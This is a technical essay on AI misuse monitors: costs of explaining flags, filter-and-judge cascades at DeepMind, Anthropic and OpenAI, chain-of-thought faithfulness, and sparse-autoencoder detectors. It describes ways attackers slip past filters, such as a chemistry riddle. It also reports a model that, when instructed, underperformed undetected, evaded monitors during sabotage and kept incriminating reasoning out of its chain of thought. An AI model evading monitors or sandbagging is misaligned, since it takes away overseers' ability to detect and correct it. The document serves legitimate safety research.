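A monitor that explains only the inputs it flags needs much less computation than one that explains every input. The saving matters most when the explainer writes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The news site AI Beat (2026) reports that each description is hundreds of tokens long.

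In this example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests of 300 tokens each, and the explainer writes 500 tokens about each activation. The table compares the 10,940 flags from the earlier worked example with the 500 that Anthropic's measured rate would produce.

| What the monitor explains | Activations explained | Tokens written | Tokens written per token of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of every request | 300 million | 150 billion | 500 |
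| Every token of 10,940 flagged requests | 3.3 million | 1.6 billion | 5.5 |
| Every token of 500 flagged requests | 150,000 | 75 million | 0.25 |
| Ten tokens of each of 500 flagged requests | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 0.008 |

Explaining every token is impractical. Anthropic's NLAs use copies of Claude, so each token of explanation takes roughly as much compute as a token of Claude's output. Explaining only the flagged requests would still take too much compute if the detector flags many of them. With 10,940 flags, the explainer would write more than five tokens for every token of traffic. The operator would have to lower the flag rate or explain only a few tokens from each flagged request.

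Shortening the explanations would save little compared with the difference between the rows. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that limited each explanation to 150 tokens. That limit would cut every figure in the last two columns by 70%.

Choosing a few tokens to explain requires knowing which ones are informative. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies this by comparing explanations from inside and outside the threatening part of a text. A poor choice of tokens could save money but leave out the reason for the flag.

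The argument from compute is much weaker for SAEs. A probe on Gemma-2-9B needs 3,584 multiplications per token. An SAE with 16,000 features needs about 57 million to compute the strengths of all its features at one layer. That is less than 1% of the roughly nine billion that the language model performs, so an operator could run the SAE on every request. Running SAEs at all 42 layers would add more than a quarter to the model's computation, and then it would make sense to run them only on flagged prompts.

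A readable detector can avoid most of even that computation. Once GateWatch has selected a rule with four features, the monitor has to compute only those four, which takes about 14,000 multiplications per token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model while adding almost no computation, but a short rule adds nearly as little. The small amount of computation a probe needs is therefore no reason to prefer a probe with a separate explainer over a short rule.

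Labelling features is a separate expense. Weng and colleagues describe detailed explanations of SAE features as prohibitively expensive, which is one reason they look for ways to select the features worth explaining. An operator with a separate explainer could label only the features that appear in flagged prompts, and do so gradually. A readable detector, by contrast, has few labels, but they need to be checked before deployment.

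### The gap between an alarm and a diagnosis

Computer security researchers faced unexplained alarms long before language models. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite extensive research. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs. A system trained on normal traffic can report that a connection is unusual, but the operator has to decide whether it is an attack. That decision depends partly on local policy, because one organisation may forbid traffic that another allows.

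Autonomous vehicles have a similar problem. Hodge and colleagues discuss a traffic-sign detector in a car designed for Europe. The detector could fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the designers planned for, on a rare European sign with too few training images, or on a common sign that it didn't learn because of how the engineers trained it. A monitor might assign the same high score in all three cases. An engineer would need to limit where the car drives in the first case, collect more data in the second and change the training in the third, but couldn't tell from the score alone which fix to choose.

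### How CADE detects and explains unfamiliar malware

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses separate components to raise an alarm and to explain it. It works alongside a classifier that assigns malware to known families. When a new family appears, the classifier may confidently assign it to an old one, because the probabilities it gives the known families have to add up to 1. CADE looks for samples that don't belong to any known family and then identifies the properties that set them apart.

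The detector compresses each sample into a short vector. During training, the system compares pairs of samples and penalises the distance d between their vectors:

- d² if the two samples are from the same family
- max(0, m − d)² if they are from different families

The first penalty pulls members of a family together, and the second separates different families until they are at least a distance m apart. CADE also trains the network to rebuild the original sample from the short vector, so that the vector keeps useful information.

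For a new sample, CADE measures the distance dᵢ to the centre of each family i. It then compares this distance with the distances of the family's own members:

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − median distance in family i| / MADᵢ

MADᵢ measures how much the members' distances vary. If a family has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a sample at distance 5 gets a score of 6. CADE flags the sample if its score is above 3.5 for every known family.

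The explainer starts from the family closest to the flagged sample and selects that family's most typical member. The explanation is a small set of features, such as the permissions an app requests. The explainer looks for the set that brings the flagged sample as close as possible to the family's centre when the typical member's values for those features replace the sample's own.

CADE does not use ordinary feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for a decision. Many attribution methods change a few features and check whether the sample crosses the boundary between two classes. Yang and colleagues found that flagged samples were usually too far from the boundary for small changes to move them across it, and in such cases these methods reveal little about which features matter. A change in distance can be measured even if the sample stays on the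 same side.

### What CADE's tests found

To test detection, Yang and colleagues left one family at a time out of training and checked whether CADE then flagged it. They used 3,317 samples of Android malware from eight families and about 130,000 records of network traffic with three types of attack. CADE's mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 on both datasets. Transcend, an earlier system, scored 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the network traffic.

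They tested the explanations by changing the features that CADE named. This tests faithfulness, because an explanation that named irrelevant features would fail. The table gives results for one hidden family from each dataset.

| Result | Android malware | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Original distance from the nearest family | 5.363 | 11.715 |
| Distance after changing random features | 5.422 | 11.546 |
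| Distance after changing features from a boundary-based method | 3.960 | 6.184 |
| Distance after changing CADE's features | 0.065 | 2.349 |
| Share of samples that crossed the detection boundary after changing CADE's features | 97.64% | 1.41% |

On the Android malware, CADE's explanations passed both tests. On the network intrusions, changing the named features removed 80% of the distance, but almost every sample remained on the wrong side of the boundary. The named features affected the score, but other features were enough to keep the flag in place, so an operator would be wrong to treat the list as a complete account of the flag.

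Attribution methods can also select features that have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues tested COIN, which explains an outlier by training simple linear classifiers to separate it from nearby samples. When they changed the features COIN selected on the Android data, the average distance rose from 5.363 to 6.219, which no one could have known from COIN's list alone.

CADE's explanations are also long, averaging 45 features for the Android malware and 16 for the network traffic. Rudin thinks people can keep about seven items in mind. An expert can still recognise a pattern in a long list. For one sample from the FakeDoc family, CADE selected 42 features, many of them about reading and sending text messages. Published reports describe FakeDoc as malware that signs victims up for paid services by text message, which distinguishes it from the family CADE had found to be closest.

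Yang and colleagues then tried CADE on 20,613 samples of Windows malware from Blue Hexagon, a security company. After training on ten families, it detected 153 of 160 new families. The explainer also found plausible differences between known malware and Tinba, a program that attacks banking websites, including the tool that compresses Tinba's code. The researchers judged these explanations themselves and did not measure whether analysts made better decisions with them.

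CADE's clearest practical benefit came from its detector, without its explanations. A malware classifier trained on an older dataset had an F1 score of 0.70 on a newer one. Yang and colleagues added 150 samples that CADE had selected, with their correct labels, and retrained the classifier, which raised the score to 0.92.

CADE's running times support the argument about computation. Explaining one network sample took an average of 3.2 seconds. Explaining all 130,702 records one after another would take almost five days, while a whole detection experiment on the same data took about 24 minutes.

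CADE and InterpGuard both separate detection from explanation, but CADE's explainer is tied much more closely to its detector. It looks for features that change the distance the flag depends on. InterpGuard's explainer doesn't use the probe's weights, so it could produce the same list for a different probe. A designer can therefore use separate components and still require the explainer to account for the detector's score.

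### Explainers in 2025 and 2026

Zenity Labs' monitor has the same structure as InterpGuard, except that it uses a second classifier to choose which SAE features to show. Other recent explainers help researchers investigate a model and do not justify individual flags. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. NLAs helped researchers find the training data that caused the problem. The researchers could see the strange answers without any interpretability method, so they needed the NLA only to help find the cause, and they could check its suggestions against the data.

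A separate explainer is also easier to improve, because engineers can replace it without changing any flags. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes an SAE adapted to safety with training data that included harmful requests, jailbreaks and safety dialogues from 51 public sources. On one dataset it yielded 58,729 safety features, 8% more than a general-purpose SAE, and 11,776 of them were not in the original set. The researchers used the features to choose training data for language models, so the value of these features for explaining flags is still unknown.

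Changes to the monitored model are harder to manage, since both the probe and the explainer depend on its activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training a new NLA for each modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit it was meant for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs worked on lightly modified versions of their original models with little loss in reconstruction accuracy, so an existing NLA may be good enough after small changes.

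If the detector is itself a neural network, an explainer can also read its activations instead of the monitored model's. Finke (2025) published code for doing this with Prompt-Guard, Meta's classifier for malicious prompts, in *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*. The classifier's internal features are part of the computation that produces the flag, so they are a better place to look for the flag's causes. An engineer would still have to change those features and check whether the classifier's score changed.

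## The case for a filter followed by a reasoning judge

In a cascade, nobody has to explain the first detector. It is a low-compute filter that scores all the traffic, and its flag only sends the item to a judge, a more capable model that examines the item again. If the judge clears the item, the user may never notice. If the judge confirms the flag, its verdict replaces the filter's and includes the reasons it wrote while deciding.

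InterpGuard labels a prompt after the probe has flagged it, so the labels can be wrong about why the probe flagged it. A judge makes a new decision and explains that decision, so its reasons don't need to match anything the filter computed. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a simpler model therefore doesn't apply to the filter, but it could still apply to the judge, which is a far bigger black box than a linear probe.

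The argument works only if the judge's verdict replaces the flag and the judge's written reasons led to that verdict. Most cascades that developers have described fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a filter flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The judge then confirms 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

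| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| The filter sends to the judge | 980 | 49,950 |
| The judge confirms | 931 | 999 |

The rates of the two stages multiply:

recall = r₁ × r₂ = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

About 48% of the final flags are correct. The single detector in the earlier example had slightly higher recall, at 95%, but fewer than 9% of its flags were correct. The filter here has a much higher false alarm rate than that detector, but the judge rejects most of the false alarms.

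The rates r₂ and f₂ must come from items that the filter passes to the judge. Measuring the judge on ordinary traffic will probably give a false positive rate that is too low, because the harmless items that reach the judge are the ones that look most like harmful ones.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate a cascade's computation as the filter's computation plus the judge's computation times the share of traffic the judge examines. They leave out harmful requests because these are a negligible share of real traffic. As an illustration, they assume a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model. If the judge is as large as the main model and examines 5% of the traffic, the cascade uses 5.1% as much computation as the main model. In their experiments, the best filters reduced computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

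However, their judge only completes a prompt with "harmful" or "not". If a judge wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each of the 50,930 requests in the example, it would write about 25 million tokens. With requests of 300 tokens each, that is 0.08 tokens for every token of traffic. In the earlier comparison, writing 500 tokens about each activation in 10,940 flagged requests came to 5.5 tokens for every token of traffic. The judge writes fewer tokens because it writes one explanation per request instead of one per activation.

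### What the filter lets through

The cascade in the example misses 69 harmful requests. The judge wrongly clears 49 of them, and if the operator keeps the judge's reasoning, an engineer who later learns of the harm can read why it cleared them. The filter lets the other 20 through without sending them to the judge, so there is no explanation for those.

The operator could look for such misses by sending a random sample of unflagged requests to the judge. But only 20 of the 949,070 unflagged requests are harmful, so the judge would have to examine about 47,000 of them on average to find one, which would nearly double its workload.

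Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can make the filter certain that a prompt is safe, the judge will never see it. A phrasing that cuts the filter's recall to 50% limits the cascade's recall to 50%, however good the judge is. They had not tested their cascades against attackers who target the filter.

An operator can reduce the risk by setting the filter's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage only uses computation and perhaps adds a short delay. Detectors that are too weak to use alone can therefore still be useful as filters. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of such conversations and the best language model caught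 55%. The researchers concluded that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users. The probes caught many more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable for a filter, although the judge would then examine at least a fifth of the harmless traffic.

### Google DeepMind's cascade for uncertain prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that looks for prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini's activations gives each prompt a score s, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges:

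- if s ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model decides
- if s ≥ τ₂, the monitor flags the prompt

When the researchers sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

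The language model's verdict replaces the probe's only when the probe's score falls in the middle range. The probe alone flags the prompts it scores highest, so flags on the most blatant attacks would come with no reasons. The operator could ask the language model to explain those flags afterwards, but it would then be explaining a decision the probe had made. Even in the middle range, the software extracts only a verdict from the model's reply, so the design as tested gives users and reviewers no reasons. A developer could ask for them in the language model's prompt.

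The case for a cascade also depends on the judge being better than the filter. The results for the researchers' chosen probe and for Flash are mixed.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
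| Misses known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash was much better than the probe at recognising an attack inside a story or a long conversation, but it flagged twice as many harmless security questions. A filter is likely to send such questions on to the judge. If the judge in the worked example confirmed 14.1% of the filter's false flags instead of 2%, final false flags would rise from 999 to about 7,000, and only 12% of the final flags would be correct.

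A larger judge did not solve the problem. Cascades with Flash did better than cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers left the cost of Pro's reasoning out of the comparison. They also wrote eight other prompts for the judge, and none reduced both false alarms and misses.

### Cascades that blend the two scores

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange.

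In the month-long test that produced the 0.05% flag rate, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. Of every million exchanges, about 55,000 got a second look and 500 were flagged. Explaining the probe's decision would have been useless for the more than 99% of sent-on exchanges that were not flagged in the end, which supports leaving the filter's decisions unexplained.

But the second classifier doesn't replace the probe's score. The system combines the two:

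final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses an exchange when the final score is above 0. A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 give 0.75, so the system refuses an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. The classifier produces only a score, but if it had also written reasons, they would have supported letting the exchange through. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, yet the formula gives the probe's score more weight.

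Anthropic has a good reason to combine the scores, since the probe and the classifier tend to make different errors and together missed substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they measured the result on, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it is. Still, an operator who uses only the judge's verdict, so that the judge's reasons explain the whole decision, would probably lose some accuracy.

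The combined system uses very little computation. An earlier cascade used a small language model as its filter, which took about a third as much computation per input as the judge and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the judge on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, that cascade used 0.33 on the filter and 0.1 on the judge, so the filter accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the filter with a probe cut the computation by a factor of about eight.

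Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight at that level. The earlier cascade had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, and at the same rate we would expect one or two in 198,000. The result is consistent with the new system being as robust as the old one, but it can't show that the probe made it more robust.

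McKenzie and colleagues also combine scores. They send the judge the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the judge's score with the probe's. This did better than the probe or the judge alone at a range of costs, even when the judge was worse than the probe. However, half of the conversations in their tests were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two classes. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the requests near the median would be typical harmless ones, and an operator would have to send the judge requests from a different range of scores.

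Their judge doesn't write any text either. Language models often refused to classify the test conversations, so the researchers supplied two ready-made answers, one for high stakes and one for low, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. A judge that had to write its own reasons could also refuse.

### OpenAI's topic filters and safety reasoners

OpenAI's monitors come closest to illustrating the argument for a reasoning judge. The GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes a filter that detects only whether content is about biology. A reasoning model then classifies the response using a taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has separate categories for help with weapons, high-risk research that also has peaceful uses, and general scientific explanations.

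This filter's flag hardly needs an explanation, because it means only that the input is about biology, which is not an accusation. Dividing the work between a filter and a judge also means that an attacker has to hide the subject of a request to get past the filter. Making the request look innocent is not enough, because innocent questions about biology go to the judge too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues show how an attacker might hide the subject with a riddle in which hydrochloric acid becomes "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift".

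The filter identified 96.0% of conversations about biology, and 73.7% of the conversations it sent to the reasoning model were about biology. On a set of difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content. The difficult cases included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the reasoning model's rates don't describe ordinary traffic. We also can't multiply 96.0% by 83.8% to get the recall of the whole cascade, because the two figures come from different tests.

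A flag can have consequences well beyond one blocked answer. OpenAI also uses automated systems and human experts to find and ban users who try to create biological threats, and may notify the police in extreme cases. A reviewer could learn from the judge's category which rule it applied, but the system card does not describe giving the judge's reasoning to the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It adds classifiers on the model's activations to the older topic classifiers, and either kind can send content to the judge. Activations might help with riddles, because a model that solves a riddle has to identify its subject. In some higher-risk uses, another activation classifier pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and the answer continues if it isn't.

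| Cascade | What the filter looks for | Weight of the judge's verdict | What the judge produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyberattack prompts | Decides alone, but only when the probe is uncertain | A verdict |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Dangerous exchanges about weapons | 45% of the final score | A score |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | 50% of the final score | A score |
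| OpenAI, misuse monitor | Sensitive topics | Decides alone on everything it receives | Reasoning and a threat category |

OpenAI gives users explanations from a different monitor, which watches for an AI agent's actions that go beyond what the user intended, such as deleting files without permission. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to resume. The explanation is immediately useful because the user knows what they asked for and can often tell whether the alarm is mistaken. It isn't always available, and OpenAI cites its commitments not to retain some customers' data as a reason. Users also can't resume a conversation held through the programming interface once the monitor stops it.

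### How a reasoning classifier applies a policy

OpenAI describes Astra's judge as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning classifier it has released for other developers to run. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and an item to classify. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. Since the policy is part of the input, the developer can change a rule by editing the text, whereas a probe would need new labelled examples and retraining.

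In the earlier example, the rule "(A or B) and not C" let through a request for a news article that explains how to make a pipe bomb, because a feature for news reporting switched the flag off. A reasoning judge given a policy that permits reporting about bombings but forbids instructions for making bombs could write that the article would contain working instructions, that the news format doesn't change this, and that the request therefore breaks the policy. A reviewer could check each step against the request and the policy without knowing anything about activations.

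AdaGuard, an academic model, offers explanations of the same kind, but its evaluation did not check whether they were true.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The order of the reasons and the verdict therefore matters. With x for the item, p for the policy, r for the reasons and v for the verdict, the two possible orders are:

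- reasons first: the model draws r from P(r | x, p), then v from P(v | x, p, r)
- verdict first: the model draws v from P(v | x, p), then r from P(r | x, p, v)

If the model gives its verdict before it writes its reasons, those reasons can't have influenced the verdict. They are post-hoc even though the same model wrote them.

Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but they may not. The model may in effect settle on a verdict while it reads the item and then write an argument for it. An engineer can test for this by changing the reasoning and having the model produce the verdict again. Suppose the judge wrote that a user had asked for exact quantities of a chemical. If the engineer negates that sentence and the verdict stays the same, the sentence was probably not decisive. It may still have contributed, since other sentences could be enough to keep the flag, just as other features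 were enough to keep most of CADE's network flags.

Writing the reasons before the verdict is more expensive because the judge has to write them for every request it receives. In the worked example, that would be 50,930 requests, including the 49,000 it clears. If the judge gave its verdict first, it could write reasons for only the 1,930 requests it flags. At 500 tokens each, this would cut the writing from 25 million tokens to about 1 million. An operator under pressure to save money therefore has an incentive to put the verdict first and explain only the flags, which would make the reasons post-hoc and leave no record of why the judge cleared the other requests.

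### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether this reasoning is faithful from whether a monitor can use it. They call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor can detect it from the reasoning or the answer better than a simple baseline could. They argue that evidence of faithfulness is not evidence of monitorability, or vice versa.

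In one study, reasoning models were given 200 pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The task resembles a safety judge's because the model reads an item, writes an analysis and reaches a verdict.

To test whether the analyses were faithful, Li and colleagues first trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-14B, one of the models, while it reread its own analyses. The probes identified which steps an analysis contained, with an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.98. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading, which is little evidence of how it had reached its verdict.

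The researchers then took the direction that a probe had linked to identifying a vulnerability and held the model's activations constant along it while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The model also stopped identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 analyses where it had previously identified one. This is modest evidence that a step the model writes down is connected to something that affects its verdict, although the verdict stayed the same in most cases.

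Li and colleagues tested whether other language models could check the judge's reasons. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the analysis, the model's answer and the correct answer, and had it rate each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's ratings matched human ratings of DeepSeek-14B's analyses 42% of the time, while rating every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models whose analyses it assessed, the jury rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

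In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this analysis, but it was wrong, because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it stop at the same null character. A plausible explanation can evidently get past an automated check even when the checker has the right answer. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it rated almost nothing as correct. Two human experts agreed with each other much more often than the jury agreed with either of them, so the explanations could be judged with some consistency.

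A monitor can also be right when nobody has confirmed that the reasoning is faithful. In a second study, Li and colleagues asked a model factual questions with added hints that appealed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A judge's high recall is therefore no evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones, although these results don't show that the written reasoning was unfaithful.

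The text a user receives may also differ from what the judge wrote. Li and colleagues point out that summarizing a model's reasoning can remove its doubts and corrections, making it look more coherent than it was. An explanation written for users may depart further, because its writer may aim for clarity or persuasion. An engineer who has tested the judge's full reasoning would still need to check that the user's version preserves the points that mattered.

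A judge that relies on another model's reasoning can also be wrong about what that model was doing if the model leaves out the decisive fact, even when the judge gives a faithful account of its own verdict. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers asked for evasion, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall.

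## How much accuracy a readable detector gives up

A detector built from SAE features can lose accuracy when it replaces the activation with those features, which leave out some information, and again when it uses only a few of them so that people can follow the rule. In GateWatch's tests with a single layer and token, moving from raw activations to SAE features lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and cutting the features down to a five-gate rule lowered it by nearly 8 more.

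Most other researchers have focused on the accuracy lost by moving to SAE features. Their results range from a loss that makes the detector useless to a clear gain, partly because they compared the SAE features with different baselines.

### Rahman's jailbreak benchmark

Rahman reports the largest losses on SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that covers eight detection methods, six datasets and four language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of probes on raw activations and on SAE features.

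| Model | Raw activations | SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the raw probe ranked a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 5% of the time, and the SAE probe did so about 29% of the time. The gap remained when Rahman tried other layers, wider SAEs, nonlinear classifiers and transfer to other data. It was smallest for the largest model, but the comparison covers only four models, and their SAEs also differ, so it doesn't show that size was the reason.

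At a strict threshold, the difference could be larger than these figures suggest. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the recall at a 1% false positive rate would be:

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.949 gives a recall of 49%, while 0.712 gives 6%. Real scores are less regular, and the Llama-2 detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC similar to 0.949 but caught only 36% of attacks. Still, a fall from 0.949 to 0.712 could reduce the share of attacks a monitor catches from about half to very few.

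The SAE probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would raise that only to 0.523, so the scores barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in either direction. The probe may have learned nothing that carried over to the test prompts, with chance putting its AUROC slightly below 0.5. Or it may have learned a pattern that indicated harm in some datasets and harmlessness in others. For example, if harmful prompts were longer than harmless ones in one dataset and shorter in another, a probe that treated length as a sign of harm would do well on the first and worse than guessing on the second.

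Rahman also combined the raw activations and the SAE features in one classifier, which recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. The SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. The combined classifier could match the raw probe by giving every SAE feature a weight of zero, so the 88% result suggests that the extra inputs led it to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The 106% result could be noise, or it could arise because SAE features are nonlinear functions of the activation, which can make some information easier for a linear classifier to use. The combined score still depends on the raw activation, so neither result helps someone who wants a readable detector.

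### Why an SAE might discard the signal

Rahman attributes the gap to the way SAEs are trained. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a common version of the training objective, which the SAE learns to make as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ controls how strongly training favours a small number of active features. The formula has no term for harm. The SAE reduces its loss most by reproducing the directions in which activations vary a lot, which may not be the ones that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

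An example with two coordinates shows how this could happen. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 for both harmful and harmless prompts, so its variance is 9. The second averages +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. If half the prompts are harmful, its variance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

An SAE that could keep only one coordinate would keep the first, because dropping it would add 9 to the average squared error, while dropping the second would add 1.25. Keeping the first preserves 9/10.25 of the variance, or 88%. But a probe on that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5, since it looks the same for both classes. A probe on the discarded coordinate would have been almost perfect:

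AUROC = Φ(2 / √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998

Keeping the second coordinate would improve the SAE's reconstruction even less if harmful prompts were rare. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, the variance of the second coordinate falls to about 0.254, and an SAE that drops that coordinate preserves 97% of the total variance. The AUROC of each coordinate stays the same.

Real SAEs have thousands of features and don't face such a stark choice. Rahman's evidence that they lose information in this way comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Within the part of the activation space related to safety, the second of these directions accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the residual, which is what the reconstruction leaves out. This fits the explanation, but the percentages are shares of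 different totals. If the reconstruction had a total variance of 10 and the residual a total variance of 1, the SAE would have kept 1.3 along that direction and lost only 0.58.

Training a linear probe on the reconstruction tests the explanation more directly. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant, so any linear probe on it is equivalent to a linear probe on the full set of features. If the reconstruction probe does well, the SAE has kept the signal, and a poor result from SAE features must have another cause, such as using too few features or fitting accidental patterns.

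### Google DeepMind's test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues ran this test as part of a larger experiment on harmful intent. They had expected a probe on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a probe on raw activations, because a probe limited to a few clear concepts should learn fewer accidental patterns.

The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset, HarmBench, with harmless ones from another, Alpaca. The study added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. It also put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting alarming words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with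 two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fit them well and also did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

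The reconstruction test showed a similar pattern. Compared with a probe on raw activations, a probe on the original SAE's reconstruction lost 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on new ones. With the SAE trained further on chat data, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Both versions of the SAE therefore kept nearly all the information needed for familiar prompts, and the loss was noticeable only on new ones.

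A loss of 0.048 is much smaller than the losses of 0.21 to 0.39 that Rahman measured on three models. If Rahman's SAEs kept as much information as this one, discarded variance would explain only a small part of those losses. But even a loss of 0.048 could matter to an operator, because under the bell-curve assumption, a fall in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 would cut recall at a 1% false positive rate from 98% to about 50%.

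Smith and colleagues also added the probes' training prompts to the data used to further train the SAE. This made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the SAE performed poorly only because it had seen too few harmful prompts. But results varied enough between training runs that a small improvement could have gone undetected.

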